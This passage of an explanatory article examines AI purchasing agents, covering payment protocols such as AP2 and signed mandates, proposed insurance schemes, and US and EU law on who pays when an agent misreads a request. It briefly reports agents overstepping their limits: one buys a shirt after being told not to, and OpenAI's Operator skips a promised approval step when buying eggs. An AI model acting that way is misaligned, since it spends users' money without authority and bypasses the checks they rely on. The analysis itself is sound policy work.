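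According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), Visa, Mastercard and American Express each give agents a limited credential in place of the real card number, and each credential works only on its own network. Visa and the internet company Cloudflare also created the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets a website verify an agent's identity and see whether it is browsing or trying to pay. A hatchery could use the protocol to confirm that an order for ducklings came from a genuine shopping agent, but not that the shopper meant to buy ducklings.

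Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, built with Google as a companion to AP2, does cover what the shopper allowed. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a chain of signed records. The first record identifies the shopper's cryptographic key. In the second, the shopper approves either a finished purchase or a set of limits. If the shopper approved limits, the agent produces two more records, one with the payment details for the card network and one with the order details for the merchant. The network can check the price without seeing what was ordered.

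### From a sentence to a payment

Suppose the rubber duck is out of stock, and the shopper asks the agent to buy one when it is back in stock. AP2 handles a purchase made while the shopper is away roughly as follows.

1. The agent interprets the request and drafts the limits: this rubber duck, quantity one, from this toy shop, for at most $10, by Thursday.
2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that runs without a language model, shows the limits to the shopper. The shopper approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the open mandates. These name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them.
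3. The shopper leaves. When the duck is back in stock, the agent fills the cart, and the merchant signs a record of the contents and price.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates. They include a hash of the merchant's record, a short code that changes if anything in the record changes.
5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the limits and releases a payment token.
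6. The merchant checks the cart against the limits. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this cart and takes the money.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary deterministic code for these checks, even at a company that uses an AI model for everything else. If the agent put the crate of 500 ducklings in the cart at step 3, the wallet's check would fail because the price was $2,000 instead of $10, and the merchant's check would fail because the item was wrong. Either failure would stop the order, so the documentation calls the worst-case impact of a bad choice by the model "strictly bounded".

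### Wrong limits with a valid signature

The bound is only as good as the limits the agent drafts at step 1. How the agent works out what the shopper wants is outside AP2's scope. If the agent takes "duck" to mean a bird, it might draft a mandate to spend up to $50 on ten live ducklings from a hatchery. Once the shopper signs it, every later check passes because the cart matches the limits.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis that mainly concerns deliberate attacks. They require companies to enforce the limits but don't assume that the limits represent what the user wanted. They found no complete public deployment of AP2 and had to build their own to test it. Nobody has published figures on how often real mandates contain a mistake, so the case for mandates has so far rested on their design.

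As a safeguard, AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it believes it should buy and the shopper to confirm it. A shopper who reads "ten live ducklings" will probably notice the mistake, but a loose limit is harder to notice. For example, a mandate that names only a seller and a maximum of $50 looks sensible, but it permits the ducklings if the seller stocks both kinds of duck.

Under AP2, when a request doesn't name a specific product, the merchant can ask the shopper to come back and confirm the conditions, but it doesn't have to. The software also wouldn't flag an order for a live animal as unusual, since one sample purchase in AP2's documentation is an adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150.

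Software can also get a spending limit wrong by confusing dollars and cents. The documentation defines the limit on a single purchase in cents, so $50 should appear as 5000. But its short example of this limit has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars, and its example of a total budget is 1000.00. If the agent's software writes a $50 budget as 5000 and the wallet interprets it as dollars, the budget becomes $5,000. The shopper could catch this error only if the screen showed the amount as the wallet would interpret it.

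Naming exact products makes misreading less likely, because the agent has to choose a particular product while the shopper can still see the choice. But it also removes much of the benefit of delegating. For example, if a toy shop replaces the chosen duck with a nearly identical model under a new product number, the purchase fails.

### Gaps between companies' records

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, criticised the records of agents' purchases. In the article's example, a shopper tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a record of an order from the shopper's account, the agent provider has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

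The retailer accepts the order because the shopper gave the agent access to the account, perhaps weeks earlier. The instruction not to buy stays in the agent provider's system, so the retailer never sees it. Geoffrey Fowler's order for eggs could have gone through in much the same way.

Luitel lists five things that would have to be in place:

- a verifiable connection between the user's account, the agent and the task
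- limits that are specific to the task
- a link between the different companies' records of the transaction
- a check before each action
- records that reveal any later alteration

In the proposed design, the agent provider keeps the original request and turns it into limits that the shopper approves. A reference number for the task then goes to the retailer and the payment service, and the retailer checks the limits before completing the order.

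Storing the shopper's original request with the mandate would help when the request is ambiguous. AP2's standard mandate fields record the limits but not the shopper's wording, so a mandate for ten ducklings doesn't show that the shopper wrote "a duck for the bath". Anyone could then compare the two and see where the mistake happened, but only after the fact unless the shopper compared them before signing.

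Luitel grants that AP2 meets some of the five requirements, but objects that it doesn't specify who bears a loss, how long companies must keep their records or how anyone retrieves them. This is accurate, since the specification leaves record-keeping and dispute handling out of its scope. It is weaker as a criticism, because a technical format can hardly settle who owes whom money. AP2's mandates also supply the link missing in the shirt example by tying the payment to the cart and both to the limits.

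The criticism applies more strongly to purchases outside AP2. An agent that pays with a card saved at a shop could bypass mandates, just as it could bypass OpenAI's wallet. Luitel's design would close this gap only if retailers agreed to check. A retailer loses a sale when it blocks an order, but it might still agree to avoid returns and disputes.

A shared reference number also creates a privacy risk, because companies could use it to link a person's activities. Luitel proposes making the number short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. According to Luitel, it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence from one company to the next.

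### Financial guarantees

In their April 2026 paper, Hua, Peng and colleagues instead propose compensating users when agents fail, which they assume will sometimes happen whatever the safeguards. Wenyue Hua, a researcher at Microsoft, explained that "probability is not a guarantee" in a statement quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*

The Agentic Risk Standard combines three old financial tools. In the paper's example, Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars, and an agent offers to do it for a $2 fee. A third party holds the fee in escrow until somebody has checked the result. An underwriter, a firm that takes on risk for a price, charges Andy a $0.20 premium and makes the agent's provider lock up $1 as collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter compensates Andy, and the provider can lose its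 collateral.

In the paper's simulation, the premium is

p × (1 − s) × M × (1 + λ).

M is the amount at risk, p is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, s is the share of M that the collateral covers, and λ is a mark-up for costs and profit. If p is 3%, s is 40% and λ is 20%, insuring a $2,000 order would cost $43.20, and insuring the $6 duck would cost 13 cents.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. With no mark-up, users insured 45% of the jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended up $1,412 in debt. With a 100% mark-up, users insured only 13% of the jobs and their average loss fell by 24%. The underwriter did worst when it charged no mark-up and missed every risky job. Its premiums were so low that users insured 82% of the jobs, and it ended up $67,483 in debt.

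The reductions in loss leave out the premiums that users paid, so the actual benefit is smaller. Hua and colleagues make clear that the simulation also used invented failure rates. They consider pricing risk the main bottleneck, and it would be difficult for purchasing agents. Published incidents don't show how often agents buy the wrong thing in ordinary use, so an underwriter would have little basis for choosing p. Many shoppers also use the same few models, so one faulty update could produce thousands of claims in a day.

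Ambiguous requests are a further problem, because the standard defines success as meeting the terms of a signed agreement. If the agreement calls for ten live ducklings and ten healthy ducklings arrive, the job has succeeded and the shopper has no claim, even if the shopper wanted something else. Hua and colleagues intend the standard to cover misalignment with what users want, but it can do so only if the agreement states the wish that the agent missed.

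If an underwriter instead paid whenever a shopper reported that an order wasn't what they meant, shoppers could claim for anything they regretted buying, and investigating a claim for a $6 duck would cost more than the duck. The proposal fits a currency exchange much better, because the amount is larger and a bank receipt can show whether the agent did what the agreement required.

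## Who pays for an order nobody meant

When no insurance covers a misread request, existing law determines who pays for the wrong order. Much of that law predates computers, because people have long sent others to buy things without saying clearly what they wanted.

### A neighbour with an unclear order

Suppose a shopper sends a neighbour to buy "a duck for the bath" on the shopper's account, and the neighbour buys ten live ducklings. Legally, the shopper is the principal and the neighbour is the agent. Whether the shopper has to pay depends largely on whether the neighbour had authority to buy the ducklings. American courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency*, allows an agent to do what the principal's words or conduct call for, and anything necessary or incidental to the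 principal's objectives, as the agent "reasonably understands" them when deciding how to act. For example, an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console.

If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the agent must interpret the word as a reasonable person in the same position would. A neighbour who knows that the grandchild collects rubber ducks therefore has no authority to buy a bird, and one who knows nothing about the grandchild still has the words "for the bath" as a clue.

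The rule allows for reasonable mistakes. If the neighbour buys a pirate duck and the shopper had pictured a plain yellow one, the shopper must pay. Older law could be harsher on people who gave unclear orders. In *Kingston v. Kincaid*, an 1806 case about a merchant's instructions for two ships, the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Pennsylvania said that ambiguous orders count most strongly against the person responsible for the ambiguity.

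Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that agency law also sometimes obliges an agent to ask for clarification, and suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals so that they ask more readily. But the Restatement's test starts from what the agent knows, and Kolt points out that how to establish this for an AI agent is still an open scientific question.

Even if the neighbour had no authority, the shopper may owe the seller. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the sale is binding if the shopper's own conduct gave the seller good reason to think the neighbour could buy on the account. The shopper would then have to recover the money from the neighbour. A shopper who knowingly keeps the ducklings ratifies the purchase, which makes it binding after the fact.

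None of this applies neatly to software, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons, and an AI purchasing agent is not a legal person. The company that provides it is a legal person and could become the shopper's legal agent. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, warn providers that this would bring fiduciary duties, including a duty to act loyally in the customer's interest.

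### What "chicken" meant

The best-known American case on an ambiguous order is *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp.* (Friendly, 1960). A Swiss company bought frozen "chicken" in two sizes from a New York seller. The larger birds, at 2½ to 3 pounds, were stewing chickens. The buyer sued because it had wanted young birds for broiling and frying.

Judge Henry Friendly found the word "chicken" ambiguous and looked beyond the dictionary for evidence of its meaning. The buyer argued that the smaller birds had to be young, because older ones don't come in that size, so the larger birds had to be young too. Friendly rejected this because a seller could fill an order for apples in two sizes with two kinds of apple. A witness for the buyer testified that "chicken" meant a broiler, but he wrote "broiler" in his own contracts when he wanted one. The contract also referred, at least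 indirectly, to government regulations that listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken.

The price also supported the seller's case. The contract price for the larger birds was 33 cents a pound. Young birds of that size cost 35 to 37 cents, while the seller could buy stewing chickens for 30. The buyer could hardly have expected the seller to knowingly sell young birds at a loss.

The buyer had also used a go-between named Stovicek. The seller's representative said he asked Stovicek what kind of chickens the buyer wanted and was told "any kind of chickens". The buyer objected that Stovicek had no authority to interpret its instructions. Friendly held that the buyer could not rely on those instructions to show what the contract meant while rejecting the interpretation of the man it had given them to. The buyer had to prove that "chicken" had the narrower meaning, and it failed.

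Stovicek's position resembles that of a purchasing agent, which suggests that a court might hold an agent's loose interpretation against the shopper. The shopper's case is weaker than the Swiss company's in one respect. The Swiss company and its seller had used the ambiguous word with each other, but the hatchery never saw the words "a duck for the bath", and its listing for 500 live ducklings was clear. The misunderstanding is entirely between the shopper and the agent, so a court would have no unclear word in the sale to interpret.

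### Contracts that no person reviewed

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. The Act's definition of an electronic agent covers even simple restocking software, and Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI purchasing agents could qualify too. So if the shopper's agent orders from the hatchery's website, the order isn't void just because no person reviewed it.

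Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*, describes section 14 as a rule of attribution, under which an agent's actions count as its deployer's. He is responding to James Toomey, a contracts scholar who argues that courts shouldn't enforce agreements between language models, because the models don't intend anything. Hoffman largely accepts the theory but thinks the disputes that reach courts will be different. Like the duck order, they will involve a person who authorised the agent but not the particular transaction, and a supplier who shipped goods in reliance on it.

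The deployer is harder to identify when one party runs the agent and another uses it. Hoffman mentions a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada to a refund promised by its website chatbot, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. But Air Canada was using the chatbot for its own business, whereas OpenAI runs a Dots agent that the shopper uses to buy things. The Act's official comment treats an electronic agent as the tool of the person it acts for, which suggests that the shopper is the deployer.

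### Whose mistakes section 10 covers

Section 10 of the Act lets people undo some mistaken orders. Its second paragraph covers an individual who makes an error while using an electronic agent "of another person", such as a seller's automated checkout, that gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must also report the error promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and not have used or benefited from them.

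A shopper fits this description if they type 500 instead of 5 on a seller's website and the site takes the order without a review page. A shopper whose own agent orders 500 ducklings doesn't seem to fit it, because the agent made the error, not the individual, and it was acting for the shopper, not for another person. The official comment supports this narrow reading by limiting the paragraph to human errors in dealing with the other party's electronic agent. It leaves an electronic agent's own errors to the rest of the section and the general law of mistake.

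Stern and Greenwood read the paragraph more broadly. In their view, customers can reverse a purchase if their own purchasing agent gave them no means to prevent or correct the error, and a provider can't remove this right with a disclaimer. The Future of Privacy Forum takes a similar view. Neither explains how this reading fits the words "of another person". One could argue that the agent belongs to its provider, so a shopper who types a careless request makes an error while dealing with another person's system.

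This argument has three weaknesses. Section 10 covers errors in transmissions between the parties to a transaction, and the provider is not a party to the sale of ducks. "Get me a duck for the bath" isn't clearly an error, since the shopper typed what they meant to type. Finally, the official comment describes the rule as an incentive for whoever sells through a machine to add a confirmation screen. Under the broad reading, the hatchery would lose a sale because software it doesn't control lacked that screen. The narrow reading therefore fits the text better, though Stern and Greenwood rightly call the practical effects of these provisions largely untested.

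The first paragraph of section 10 may be more useful. The official comment describes a buyer who orders 100 widgets but whose own system changes the order to 1,000. If the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have detected the change, and only the buyer followed it, the buyer can get out of the order. Checking AP2's signed mandates might count as such a procedure. If a seller agreed to check them but shipped 500 ducklings when the mandate was for one rubber duck, the shopper would have a reasonable argument. The paragraph wouldn't help a shopper who had signed a mandate for ten live ducklings, because the check would have found nothing wrong.

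The remaining option is the general law of mistake. A party can sometimes escape a contract if they were mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake makes the contract materially worse for them, and they don't bear the risk of it. Either the other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the agent left a note mentioning the conference in Texas. Similarly, an order for 500 ducklings with the delivery note "for the bath, flat 12" might give a hatchery reason to suspect a mistake, though an order for ten probably wouldn't.

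### Disputing the payment

A shopper who can't cancel the sale may ask the bank to reverse the payment. The main US protection for debit cards and transfers from bank accounts is Regulation E, which limits what consumers lose to unauthorised transfers. An unauthorised transfer is one that another person initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or other means of access.

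This exclusion is the main obstacle for someone who let an agent pay. Official guidance applies it to a family member or co-worker who borrows a card and spends more than the owner allowed. The owner is liable for all of the spending until they tell the bank that the borrower may no longer use the card. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats AI agents the same way and describes disputes between users and their banks as largely settled. It places the real risk in disputes between users and the platforms that make payments for them.

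Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) describes the matter as open because regulators haven't decided whether an AI agent counts as a person who received access. A white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association finds that existing protections have "an uncertain application" to agents' payments. A ruling that software is not a person might not help the shopper, because a bank could then argue that no other person initiated the transfer and that the shopper made it with a tool.

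Regulation E also covers "incorrect" transfers, and Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may end up paying for agents' mistakes. The bank's liability would be easier to argue if the agent had approved a $45 payment and the bank had sent $450. If the hatchery charged $45 for ducklings that cost $45, the transfer was correct even though the agent chose the wrong product.

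Credit cards come under a separate rule, Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and a shopper who saved a card for an agent to use has arguably given it at least one of these.

Card networks also have their own dispute procedures, which let a bank take a payment back from the seller. A shopper can dispute goods that differ from their description, but this ground doesn't cover ten healthy ducklings that arrive as described. According to Chargeflow, the October 2026 edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for anything done by the company that provides the agent. The rules also require the agent to follow the cardholder's criteria, but they don't add a new way to dispute a purchase.

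Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. It also relayed advice from Aaron Painter, head of the identity verification company Nametag, to give an agent a separate account with a limited balance. The balance would cap the agent's spending however courts rule on its authority.

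### Sending the order back

If the goods can be returned, there may be no need to decide who misread the request. In the United States, no general federal law gives online shoppers a right to return unwanted goods, so they usually depend on the seller's policy. A toy shop that offers free returns will take back a rubber duck whoever chose it, but a hatchery probably won't take back live birds.

European Union law gives consumers 14 days after delivery to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. The seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, and the consumer usually pays for the return. A shopper in Germany whose agent bought a carton of 500 rubber ducks could therefore recover most of the money without proving what the agent was told to buy.

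The right has exceptions for some things that people might ask agents to buy, including personalised goods, food that spoils quickly, and hotel rooms or event tickets for a particular date. A hatchery might argue that ducklings count as goods that spoil. Even if it lost, the shopper would have to arrange transport for 500 birds. The right also doesn't compensate for a missed occasion, such as the grandchild's visit on Saturday.

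### The position in late 2026

In November 2026, Chargeflow found no law in force in the United States, the European Union or Britain written specifically for purchases by AI agents. The company sells tools that help merchants fight payment disputes, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its finding is consistent with the bankers' and law firms' accounts. The British Treasury had finished consulting on whether to change its payment rules for agents but hadn't published a response. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that it was not the time for new laws on AI agents, though he warned companies against using agents to escape blame.

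The European Commission has gone furthest, proposing a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November that would make agent providers offer three settings. The consumer could confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet certain criteria (such as a price above a maximum), or let the agent buy alone. Whatever the setting, a provider with a financial interest in a purchase would have to disclose that interest and ask for confirmation. Consumers would keep their usual rights, including withdrawal, even if the agent bought alone. Fines could reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

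The proposal leaves the validity of contracts to national law, so it wouldn't determine who pays for the ducklings. It still needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council, and would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

### Where the loss should fall

The usual argument for making the shopper pay is that the shopper chose to use the agent and wrote the request. Hoffman adds that if "my agent did it, not me" became a complete defence, people would deploy agents more aggressively and disclaim responsibility more often. Shoppers who pay for mistakes have good reason to set caps, read approval screens and write clearer requests, although clearer requests are of limited help because nobody can state a preference they haven't formed.

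The provider has more control over how often the agent asks questions. It designs those questions, sees mistakes across many users, and can spread their cost through its prices. But if the provider had to pay for every mistake, it could make the agent ask too many questions, since it doesn't directly pay for the shopper's time. Shoppers could also claim that the agent misread their instructions when they simply regret the purchase.

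Suppose, as before, that an agent is 97% sure of its choice and a question takes $0.50 worth of the shopper's time. Asking is worthwhile if a mistake would cost $2,000, but not if it would cost $8. The table shows how much the provider would save on average by asking, if the answer prevents the mistake.

| Who pays for a mistake | Provider's saving if a mistake costs $8 | Provider's saving if a mistake costs $2,000 |
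|---|---|---|
| The shopper | $0 | $0 |
| The provider | $0.24 | $60.00 |
| The shopper up to $50, the provider above that | $0 | $58.50 |

When the shopper pays, the provider has no direct reason to ask about either order, though it may lose customers. If the provider pays instead, it has a reason to ask about both. Splitting the loss gives the provider a reason to ask only about the large order, which also suits the shopper. But an agent could then order ducklings for $45 every week at no cost to its provider, so the shopper's share would also need a yearly limit.

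Providers can also try to shift the loss back to the shopper with an approval screen. Stern and Greenwood point out that a customer who could have corrected an order but didn't has arguably adopted it. This encourages providers to add approval steps, but not necessarily ones that people read. In Yan's study of permission rules, participants approved most of the overreaching actions the assistant asked them about. If a click always moved the loss to the shopper, a provider would gain as much from a screen that put "500 live ducklings" in small print as from one that displayed it prominently. A fairer rule would make the provider pay when its screen omitted or misstated the item, quantity or total. The provider should also pay when its agent skips a promised approval step, as OpenAI's Operator did when it bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler.

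The case for making the seller pay is weaker, because the seller usually sees only a valid order. If sellers had to pay for every misreading, they would probably raise prices, limit quantities or refuse orders from agents. But a seller can sometimes prevent a mistake more easily than anyone else. A hatchery could hold any order for 500 ducklings to a residential address until the customer confirmed it, which would take one message and a short delay. A seller couldn't catch an order for a rubber duck in the wrong colour this way, because nothing about the order would look unusual.
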